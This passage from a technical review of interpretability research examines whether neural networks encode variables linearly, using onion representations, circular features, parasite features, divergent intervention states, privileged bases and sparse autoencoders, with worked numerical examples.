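Two networks can solve the same task without meeting these assumptions. They can both label every picture correctly but give quite different scores, so their final layers need not be weakly aligned. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks, but the theorem assumes agreement that training may not produce.

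It is also unclear how close trained networks come to being minimal. The first theorem's guarantee covers only the share of units that the task requires, so if a task needs 600 units in a layer of 1,000, the guarantee covers 60% of the layer. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that this share is often moderate or high, but nobody has measured it. They see no reason training should favour the exceptional weights, though they leave this open as well.

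There is a version for approximate agreement, but it can weaken quickly with depth. The guaranteed share of matching units is

1 − e² × (L₁² × L₂² × …) / ((1 − θ)² × d),

where e is the error in the final layer, each L limits how much the error can grow going back one layer, θ is how closely units must match, and d is the number of units. As an illustration, take 1,000 units, θ = 0.9, and L = 2 for each of five layers. The product of the squares is 1,024, and a final error of 0.1 makes the formula slightly negative, so it guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the constants for real networks. They do reproduce measurements from image classifiers that started from different random weights. The classifiers were close to linear agreement before each ReLU and further apart after it, which fits the theory.

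Even if all the assumptions held, the theorems would relate one network to another, not a network to an algorithm. If one network encodes a variable linearly, the linear map between the networks implies that the other does too, and the same holds for non-linear encodings. The theorems therefore support comparing networks with linear maps, but they don't show that networks encode variables linearly.

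### An encoding that no linear map can separate

The clearest example of a non-linear encoding comes from small recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks to read up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them. A GRU network reads one symbol at a time and keeps all its memory in a single list of numbers, its *state*. While repeating the sequence, it receives each symbol it has just produced as its next input. Networks of every size repeated at least 95% of sequences without error.

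The smallest networks seem to store a symbol's position in the size of its contribution to the state. A toy version with four symbols and a state of two numbers shows how this can work. Give the symbols these directions:

a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (−1, 0), d = (0, −1)

Multiply the first symbol in the sequence by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01, and add them up. For the sequence b, a, c, the state is

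(0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (−1, 0) = (0.09, 1).

To repeat the sequence, the network goes through the following steps.

1. Compare (0.09, 1) with the four directions. The closest is b, so output b.
2. Subtract b, which leaves (0.09, 0). Multiply by 10 to get (0.9, 0). The closest direction is now a, so output a.
3. Subtract a, which leaves (−0.1, 0). Multiply by 10 to get (−1, 0), which is c.

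Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next. To change the second symbol from a to d, we add 0.1 × (d − a) to the state, which gives (−0.01, 0.9). The same steps then produce b, d, c, so only the second symbol changes.

No linear map can isolate the second symbol in this example. Such a map would be a projection w·h that doesn't depend on the first symbol, so w·a, w·b, w·c and w·d would have to be equal. But c is the opposite of a, so w·c = −w·a, and the two are equal only if both are zero. The same is true of b and d, so w must be (0, 0), and the projection carries no information. The variables can't be read off by projection because all three positions use the same directions, even though the state is a weighted sum of directions, as the strong form of the linear hypothesis requires.

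Csordás and colleagues tested three kinds of intervention on the trained networks. They used DAS to look for a separate subspace for each position, and then for each pair of neighbouring positions. For the onion intervention, they learned a direction for every symbol and a scale for every position, then added the scaled difference between the new symbol's direction and the old one's. The table gives the share of interventions that worked.

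| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each neighbouring pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

A researcher who allowed only linear maps would have concluded that the two smallest networks have no separate variable for each position. However, the onion intervention also works in the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position, so its success is not enough to show that a network stores symbols in an onion representation.

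Other evidence also suggests that the small networks store symbols at shrinking scales. As these networks read a sequence, the gates that let in new symbols close gradually and all together, which would produce such scales. In the largest network, the gates of different units close sharply at different positions. DAS also succeeded on small networks trained without feeding their outputs back in, so network size doesn't explain why it failed on the others. When Csordás and colleagues trained probes on the 64-number state, neither a linear probe nor a more powerful non-linear one could decode the whole sequence at once, but probes that decoded and removed one symbol at a time could recover it. Such probes fit the architectural bottleneck principle, because the network's own decoder works the same way.

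Small networks probably do this because they lack space. Thirty symbols and nine positions make 270 combinations, and a state of 64 numbers has too few independent directions to give each combination its own. An onion representation needs only 30 directions, but the network can only retrieve its contents in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could do something similar, since they also store a lot in limited space, but they did not test this.

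### A circle can still be linear

A variable can need several dimensions without being non-linear in this sense. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week, and the months, in circles that follow calendar order. The paper calls a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be two separate features that happen to occur together, but the two coordinates of a circle can't, because each limits the values the other can take.

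Suppose an alignment map has to handle the days of the week, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). If the map gives the variable only one direction, copying Wednesday's first coordinate into Monday's state produces (−0.22, 0), which is close to the centre and far from every day. Copying both coordinates produces Wednesday exactly, so a rotation that gives the variable two dimensions works. The next layer can also pick out a day linearly, because Wednesday has the largest projection of any day onto its own direction.

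Engels and colleagues say that their features are linear because each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and that their title refers only to the number of dimensions. They challenge the claim that every concept has a single direction, but DAS doesn't depend on that claim. The weekday variable has its own plane, and the shape its values form within that plane doesn't matter for an interchange intervention. In an onion representation, however, several variables share a subspace, and no linear map can give each its own.

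### Curved paths between values

More recent work has found many such shapes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports curves and surfaces for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. Researchers usually call such a shape a *manifold*, though Bhalla and colleagues admit that the word is "partly hope".

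In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether the curves matter for behaviour. They asked the same Llama model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activations in small steps from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line.

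The weekday circle shows why the path could matter. Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43), so the point halfway along the straight line from Monday is about (0.05, 0.22), near the centre, where there is no day. The point halfway along the curve is between Tuesday and Wednesday. In the experiments, following the curve moved the model's answer smoothly through the days in between, while following the straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model gives without intervention. For weekdays the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line, and for ages it was 5.21 and 13.49. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that predicts numbers from a bell curve. Moving its activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700 made the predictions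 too spread out by the time the mean reached 500.

Straight paths therefore miss something, but these results don't show that linear maps do. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curves inside a 64-dimensional subspace found with a linear method. Bhalla and colleagues likewise define each manifold as lying inside a flat subspace. An interchange intervention on the whole subspace copies in a value from a real input, so it doesn't pass through the points between the old value and the new one.

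Researchers also dispute whether those in-between points have any meaning in the model. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that Llama's weekday circle is better described as seven separate states. They moved the activations around the circle in an early layer at a steady speed, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Later layers and the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. When they did the same in layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had worked, the change was smoother, perhaps because that layer mostly prepares the output.

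Engels and colleagues reported that the time of day shifts a weekday's position towards the day before or after, which suggested a continuous scale. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding "very rainy" shifted the position by a similar amount. When the model had to predict an hour, pushing the activations along the circle barely changed its answer, while an equally strong push off the circle changed it by one or two hours. So the curve between the days may be there because the researchers chose to join seven points.

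Even a clear circle may play no part in the calculation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how the same model answers questions like "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in ordinary arithmetic, and later converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around a circle of months.

They used DAS to find where this happens. In layer 18, eight-dimensional subspaces held the starting month just before the feedforward step and the answer after it, with an IIA near 100% in both cases. At that position in the text, a circle for the answer appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. Copying the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". When they copied from the question about months into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes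 114. The model does use circles for the addition itself, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits base-10 arithmetic. A linear map located the variables here, while the circle of months would have suggested the wrong algorithm.

### Is any variable in a large language model known to be non-linear?

Geiger and colleagues write that there is no known example of a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. Barez and colleagues see substantial evidence that not all representations are well described as linear, citing work on onion representations, circular representations of weekdays, month arithmetic and curved steering. These statements are compatible because Barez and colleagues use "linear" to mean a single direction, while Geiger and colleagues use it to mean a subspace.

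None of those four cases contradicts the claim by Geiger and colleagues. The onion networks are small and learned only to repeat symbols. The other three cases involve large language models, but the variables lie in linear subspaces. A counterexample would need a variable that interventions can change on new inputs using a non-linear map, but that no linear map can change without disturbing other variables. The condition about other variables matters because a researcher can always change a variable by copying the entire layer.

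The lack of known nonlinear encodings is weak evidence that none exist. As Csordás and colleagues point out, most methods can find only linear encodings, and a researcher who finds nothing with DAS will often conclude that the variable isn't there. The evidence is stronger when a linear search succeeds almost perfectly, as it did for the months, although a linear map can also succeed for the wrong reasons.

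Whether an encoding is linear can also depend on which variable researchers look for. Geiger and colleagues mention a GPT model trained on moves from the board game Othello, which at first seemed to represent the board non-linearly. That was when researchers looked for each piece's colour, black or white. Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe worked well when it was used to predict whether a piece belonged to the player about to move. Let m = 1 if the piece belongs to that player and −1 if not, and let t = 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The piece is black when m × t = 1. No linear function of m and t equals their product, so a network can encode ownership and turn linearly while the piece's colour appears non-linear.

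## Can a linear map still report a role that the network does not have?

A rotation could not produce the relabelling that gave the small equality circuit a new variable, but it can combine unrelated parts of a network's activity. An interchange intervention on the combination may then succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens in a network of three hidden units.

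### Joining an idle unit to a silent one

The network takes a number x and outputs the same number:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it *disconnected*. The second unit is *dormant*, meaning it could affect the output but has the same value for every input. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

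With a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 5, copying h₃ from the source makes the output 5, as it should. Copying h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output. But we can also copy the component along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, (0.71, 0.71, 0). The source's projection onto this direction is larger than the base's by 2.83, and adding 2.83 times the direction to the base state gives (3, 2, 1).

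| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with h₃ from the source | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with h₁ from the source | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with h₂ from the source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with the halfway direction from the source | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The halfway direction works as well as h₃ for any base and source. The difference in h₁ supplies the information about the source, and h₂ supplies the effect on the output.

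Makelov and colleagues then looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small, using the task of choosing between two names that was also used with the Pythia models. They used DAS to find a single direction for the order of the names in the feedforward part of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. A weight matrix turns the activations of this part's 3,072 hidden units into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on anything later. These dimensions are the matrix's *null space*. In the small network, h₁ is in the null space.

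If the direction's effect comes from a disconnected part, removing that part should remove most of the effect. The researchers measured how much each intervention reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 0% means no change, and one above 100% means the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is the aim of the swap. They repeated the test on the *residual stream*, the running total to which every part of a transformer adds its output. There they removed the part of the direction that cannot enter three attention heads known to use the order of the names.

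| Part copied from the source | Feedforward part | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream hardly depends on a disconnected component, but the one in the feedforward part does. Copying all the activations in the feedforward part makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the feedforward weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is little evidence of what that part of the model has learned.

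### Illusion or discovery?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". (Geiger, one of the creators of DAS, is also an author of the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published at a conference.) They point out that the small network can be described in another way. Since 2h₂ equals (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂), we can write the output as

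y = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃

On every ordinary input, all three terms equal x, so the network computes x − x + x. On this description, it copies its input in two ways, and the halfway direction is the first x. Replacing either positive term with the source's value gives the source's answer.

Makelov and colleagues accept this algebra and acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer can exchange the roles of the good and bad directions, so the distinction is artificial in such a small network. The two sides disagree about whether contributions that always cancel belong in an account of what a network does. Wu and colleagues consider these contributions facts about distributed representations that a good method should find. Activations vary with the input in many directions, and Wu and colleagues see no reason for this variation to avoid the null space of the next weight matrix.

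Makelov and colleagues doubt that such cancelling pairs are meaningful. They argue that a direction like this probably exists in every feedforward layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and that it would be surprising if all of these layers took part in the task. They also think the boundaries between components matter, because attention heads and feedforward layers seem to do different kinds of work. They concede that the case for calling the result an illusion is much weaker if an analysis may mix activations across those boundaries. Their argument therefore relies on a view about which parts of a network are natural units, which the definition of causal abstraction does not supply.

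Wu and colleagues also argue that the null-space test rejects good directions. Without its null-space part, the direction of h₃ shrinks from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that copying along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8. But the remainder has a length of 0.45, and the formula for copying along a direction requires a length of 1. Copying along the rescaled remainder raises the output to 5, so h₃ passes. (Wu and colleagues mistakenly state in a footnote that rescaling would make the shortfall larger.) The halfway direction passes too, because with a single output, all directions that affect it have the same remainder after rescaling. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works, and the evidence has to come from GPT-2.

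That evidence is also disputed. The feedforward direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Wu and colleagues conclude that DAS found nothing there. They also say the percentages in the table can mislead, since a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as about 50% without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to the same behavior, and three with effects this large would together change the answer.

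In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL replace one fact with another, for example by completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction fits only the uninteresting algorithm "return the source's answer". The objection does not apply to the experiment with names, because its test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

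### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a more general problem that can arise without null spaces or dormant units, so checking for those is not enough to rule it out. They add one neuron to a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". The neuron's value is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. It has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before. Yet a linear map can make it appear that the subject's gender controls the verb's number, so that "The woman next to the counter" calls for "are".

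Suppose the model's state has only two coordinates. The first, g, is the new neuron, and the second, n, is −3 for singular subjects and 3 for plural ones. The model outputs "are" when n is above zero. The base is "the man", with the state (−1, −3), and the source is "the woman", with the state (1, −3).

If we rotate by 45 degrees and copy along the direction halfway between g and n, we get (0, −2), and the model still outputs "is". No other rotation does better, because the shift in n can be at most half of the difference in g. But we can also rewrite the state as (g, n − 3g), which is a linear and invertible change of coordinates. The base becomes (−1, 0) and the source becomes (1, −6). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (1, 0). To convert back, we add 3g to the second coordinate, which gives (1, 3), and the model outputs "are".

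Variables stored along non-perpendicular directions need maps of this kind, but the same freedom lets this map detect gender and change number.

Sutter and colleagues define a *discriminative direction* as one that separates inputs into two classes, with the projection above some threshold d for one class and below −d for the other. A *steering direction* controls the output, producing one kind when the projection is above a threshold t and another when it is below −t. An alignment map finds a *parasite feature* if it uses a discriminative direction to move the state along a steering direction, and the two directions are causally independent in the model.

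Their Theorem 1 gives conditions under which a linear map can do this. The two directions must not be parallel, and the classes must be far enough apart. Let k be the shift along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative direction, which was 3 in the example. Two inputs from different classes differ by more than 2d. The resulting shift must carry even the most distant state past the threshold, so we need 2dk ≥ m + t, where m is the largest projection of any state onto the steering direction. Two inputs from the same class differ by at most some amount s, and here the shift must not reach the threshold. That requires sk < c, where c is the smallest distance between any state and a threshold. A suitable k exists if

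c / s > (m + t) / 2d

This inequality does not depend on whether the network ever uses the first direction to set the second. Rotations cannot amplify a difference, so a second theorem for rotations has stricter conditions, including d > m + t.

The proof of Theorem 1 also assumes that the network gives the algorithm's answer in ordinary runs, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. In the gender example, if base and source are both "the woman", the swap changes nothing and the model outputs "is", but the algorithm requires "are". The theorem therefore covers only swaps between a masculine and a feminine subject here. It covers all swaps when the network solves the task.

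### Gender agreement and carrying the one

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasite features in real models using a class of maps they call *rotation+linear*. Such a map rotates the whole state and then applies an invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, which adds only four parameters to the rotation. The intervention copies one of these two coordinates.

For the gender task, the maps were trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 new pairs. In Pythia-1B, rotation+linear made the subject's gender control the verb more effectively than rotations did, and its effect was strongest in layer 4. In Qwen2-1.5B, rotation+linear raised the odds of the intended verb about 17-fold on average in the best layer, compared with 8-fold for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the increases were 12-fold and 13-fold, so a rotation did just as well. A model that strongly prefers "is" might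 still output "is" after such a change in odds.

The second task matters more because no researcher would propose that gender controls verb number. Llama-3.1-8B gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right. MIB, a benchmark of interpretability methods, suggests that such a model might use a variable for whether to carry a one. The base prompt "The sum of 27 and 64 is" involves a carry, and its answer is 91. If the source is 18 plus 11, which has no carry, copying the variable from the source into the base should change the answer to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable. When rotation+linear was trained on 34,400 pairs and tested on 1,000 new ones, at least 96.6% of interventions in layer 20 gave the expected answer.

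A researcher could easily have reported this as the discovery of the carry variable. Sutter and colleagues checked it in three ways. They first moved test prompts to many points across the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the answer rose or fell by 10 along the other. The original prompts all lay in a middle region where the answer stayed the same. In the same test on ordinary subject-verb agreement, each prompt lay in the region that produces its own verb.

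Next they removed both coordinates from the model's state, and accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed two random dimensions instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%. The model can therefore add almost as well without the two coordinates, although later layers may compensate for the missing information.

The third check is the most convincing. They trained new maps that used the same difference between carry and no carry to change the answer by 1, 2, and so on up to 9, so that 91 might become 84. Each of these maps also reached at least 96.6%. A carry should not change a sum by 7, so an equally high score for a change of 10 is poor evidence that the model uses the carry variable in this place. The model may still have a carry variable elsewhere, or encode it non-linearly.

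Parasite features can differ from the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, which Sutter and colleagues treat as a special case. The discriminative direction does not have to lie in a null space, and may be a real feature that the model uses for something else. The steering direction can be active in ordinary runs, as the direction for verb number is, and the two directions may concern quite different concepts. Wu and colleagues' defence of null spaces does not cover this wider class, because the connection between the two directions makes these features spurious.

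Requiring a map to be linear rules out maps that compute a variable through non-linear steps, but it still allows maps that connect an existing variable to an output that the variable does not control.

### States that no input produces

A patched state combines parts of two runs, so the network may never reach it by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that this is almost unavoidable. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides run along the axes. The paper also reports that three common methods, including Boundless DAS, shift the states of language models away from their natural ones.

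They count a shift as harmless if it makes no difference to the computation that a claim is about. The simplest case is a shift in the null space of the next weight matrix. A shift is also harmless if later layers use only the sign of a quantity and the shift changes it from 2 to 5, even if 5 never occurs together with the other activations. Whether a shift is harmless depends on the claim, because a shift that cancels out in a whole matrix multiplication still changes the individual products within it. In the network with three hidden units, moving h₁ from 1 to 3 is harmless by this standard, but moving h₂ from 0 to 2 is not.

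The shifts they call pernicious activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs of the relevant kind. One of their examples has four activations and three ReLU units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the three is above zero, and "B" otherwise. Class A inputs produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). A common way to turn a B state into an A state is to add the difference between the class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). For the first B state, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The answer changes to "A" as intended, but only because u₃ is now 0.5. Since u₃ is zero for all four natural states, the experiment would seem to confirm a mechanism that the network does not use on any natural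 input.

Such a shift can also have effects that the experiment misses. In an extended version of the network, with a third class and an extra input for context, the patched state gives "A" in some contexts. In others it gives the third class, which no natural state would give there. Finding every such case would require testing all possible contexts.

As a partial remedy, the researchers added a term to DAS training that keeps each patched state close to the average of natural states with the same high-level variable values. With a small weight on this term, patched states in a 7-billion-parameter language model moved closer to natural ones and IIA did not fall. In small artificial networks, maps trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training. The researchers stress that smaller shifts only make hidden pathways less likely, and that they have no general method for telling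 harmful shifts from harmless ones.

### Which added tests would catch these maps?

Testing on new inputs exposed the flexible maps that fitted an untrained model, but it does not expose parasite features. All the maps above succeeded on new pairs of inputs. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues made Llama's judgement of a review depend on whether it was about food or entertainment, when it should depend on the adjectives. The intended judgement became 37 times more likely relative to the other, on nouns and adjectives absent from the training set. These maps generalise because a trained model represents the topic similarly across nouns, and the judgement similarly across reviews. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly argue that a successful intervention supports the claim that changing these activations changes the output under the tested conditions, but not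 the claim that the activations are the mechanism behind the behaviour.

Requiring patched states to stay within the normal range catches more, but a single swap can still pass. In the gender example, the patched state was (1, 3), which is the state for "the women". Sutter and colleagues also point out that a patched state may be one the model reaches from other inputs. The opposite swap fails the check, because copying from "the man" into "the woman" produces (−1, −9), and no sentence has a value of −9 for number. The check should therefore include swaps in both directions.

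It also needs a definition of the normal range. In the network with classes A and B, the researchers moved the patched state to the nearest mixture of A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the answer went back to "B". They conclude that the unnatural shift caused the effect. But that mixture is not a natural state either. It lies midway between the two A states, much as the centre of the weekday circle lies between the days, and the network does not class it as "A".

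The most direct test is whether the two directions are independent, but nobody has an exact definition of independence. Sutter and colleagues offer two conditions, either of which they think is sufficient in general. The first is that the two features are unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are. The second is that moving the state along one direction does not affect the boundary that the other sets. The first condition does not apply to the carry, because the carry should affect the tens digit. A researcher who proposes a plausible algorithm will usually have the same problem, and has to rely on measurements like the three checks on the carry map.

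Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, recommend intervening on the parts that an explanation leaves out. They compared more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems with known explanations. Only causal measures that included such interventions reliably distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones. This would work in the gender example, because changing the leftover coordinate n − 3g changes the verb, although the proposed algorithm makes the verb depend on gender alone. It is harder to apply to the carry, because the leftover coordinates also contain the digits, so they should affect the answer.

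A check that takes less work is to copy the whole state at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction has a larger effect than the whole state, the rest of the state must have the opposite effect on the output. In GPT-2's feedforward part, for example, the direction scored 46.7% and the whole state −8%, so the rest accounts for roughly −55%. A larger effect than the whole state's does not by itself prove that a direction is spurious, because the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also had one (140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state).

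Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to how researchers train DAS. The usual objective keeps rewarding larger effects even after they exceed what the network itself produces. In one small model, the learned direction moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of the excess just before the output, without changing the class of maps.

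## Do single neurons or sparse features pick out the right variables?

An axis-aligned map can only sort whole units into groups, which removes almost all of the freedom that parasite features depend on. But in the trained equality network, groups of units scored far lower than rotations. A researcher who still prefers units needs a reason to think they differ from other directions in activation space, and in some layers there is one.

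### When a rotation changes nothing

Suppose one layer computes h = W₁x and the next computes y = W₂h, with no nonlinearity in between. If R is a rotation, or any other invertible linear map, we can replace W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹ without changing the network's output for any input. This changes the coordinates of h, but the network's computation gives no reason to prefer the old coordinates to the new ones. Researchers say that such a layer has no *privileged basis*, where a basis is a choice of coordinate axes.

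A ReLU between the two layers breaks this symmetry. Take z = (1, −1), which ReLU turns into (1, 0). If we first rotate z by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves this unchanged because neither number is negative, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Changing the next layer's weights can't fix this for all inputs, because ReLU changes the function's slope where a unit crosses zero, and the rotation moves those points.

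A ReLU network computes the same function if we reorder the units in a layer, or if we multiply a unit's input by a positive number and divide its output by the same number. Neither change mixes units, so the units are a special set of coordinates for a layer with an element-wise non-linearity (one that acts on each unit separately). DAS can still use rotations there, but it then describes the layer in coordinates that the ReLU does not act on one at a time.

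The hidden units of a transformer's feedforward layers have a privileged basis because they go through ReLU or a smoother function like it. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains that the residual stream's coordinates should have no special significance, because the other parts of the model read from it and write to it through weight matrices. This would make axis-aligned maps reasonable for the feedforward hidden units but arbitrary for the residual stream.

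### Outliers that the theory did not predict

In practice, some coordinates of the residual stream stand out. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with absolute values above 6.

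They also used a test that needs no threshold. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a bell curve. *Kurtosis* measures how much of a distribution lies in its extremes, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the extreme values depended on the original coordinates.

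Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the outliers. The first was layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream and treats its coordinates slightly differently from other directions. They replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike, and the outliers remained. To test whether rounding error was the cause, they rotated the residual stream of the trained model and adjusted all the weight matrices to match. The model's performance hardly changed. They also trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the other parts of the model. These models learned equally well, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was about 3.

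This left Adam, the optimiser, as the main suspected cause. Adam scales the update to each weight by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. Because it does this separately for each weight, rotating the weights before training would lead to a different model. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) would produce the same model, just rotated. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model with each optimiser. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed around 0 with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but computed its running estimates in rotated coordinates, which practically eliminated the outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training*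 (2024) also reports more extreme activations with Adam than with SGD in a simple image classifier, so the effect isn't limited to transformers.

A coordinate can therefore be unusual without being necessary for what the model does. The original model and its rotated copy compute the same function, and every component adds the same information to the residual stream. But a claim that residual coordinate 512 plays the role of some variable could be true of one and false of the other. An axis-aligned claim about the residual stream depends partly on how the model was trained. A claim about feedforward units avoids this problem, since rotating their activations would change the function.

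### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

A privileged basis is a reason to look at individual neurons, but doesn't guarantee that each one corresponds to a single variable. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature a direction, which works if only a few features are active at once.

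For example, suppose two units have to record which of three topics a sentence is about. We can give the topics directions 120 degrees apart:

chess = (1, 0), cooking = (−0.5, 0.87), sailing = (−0.5, −0.87)

For a sentence about cooking, the state is (−0.5, 0.87). Its projection is 1 onto the cooking direction and −0.5 onto each of the others, so three ReLU units in the next layer could output 1 for cooking and 0 for the other two topics. Neither of the two original units represents a single topic, because the first responds to all three and the second is positive for cooking and negative for sailing.

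The scheme gets worse as more topics are active. For a sentence about chess and cooking, the state is (0.5, 0.87), and the readout for each of the two topics is 0.5 instead of 1. When all three topics are active, their directions cancel and the state is (0, 0), the same as for a sentence about none of them.

Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. The small network that rotates p and q by 20 degrees has as many units as variables, but its units still respond to both variables, and a rotation is enough to separate them. In the example with three topics, no rotation can give each topic its own coordinate, because there are only two coordinates.

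### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) replaces the units with a larger set of learned directions. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and others have since trained SAEs on much larger models. An SAE computes

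z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the list of activations and z is a longer list of feature values, most of them zero. The function σ, such as ReLU, prevents negative values. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the full set of directions is the *dictionary*. The output ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h by adding up the directions of the active features. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

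‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, increases with total feature activity, and λ sets its weight. Researchers fix the length of each direction at 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the directions.

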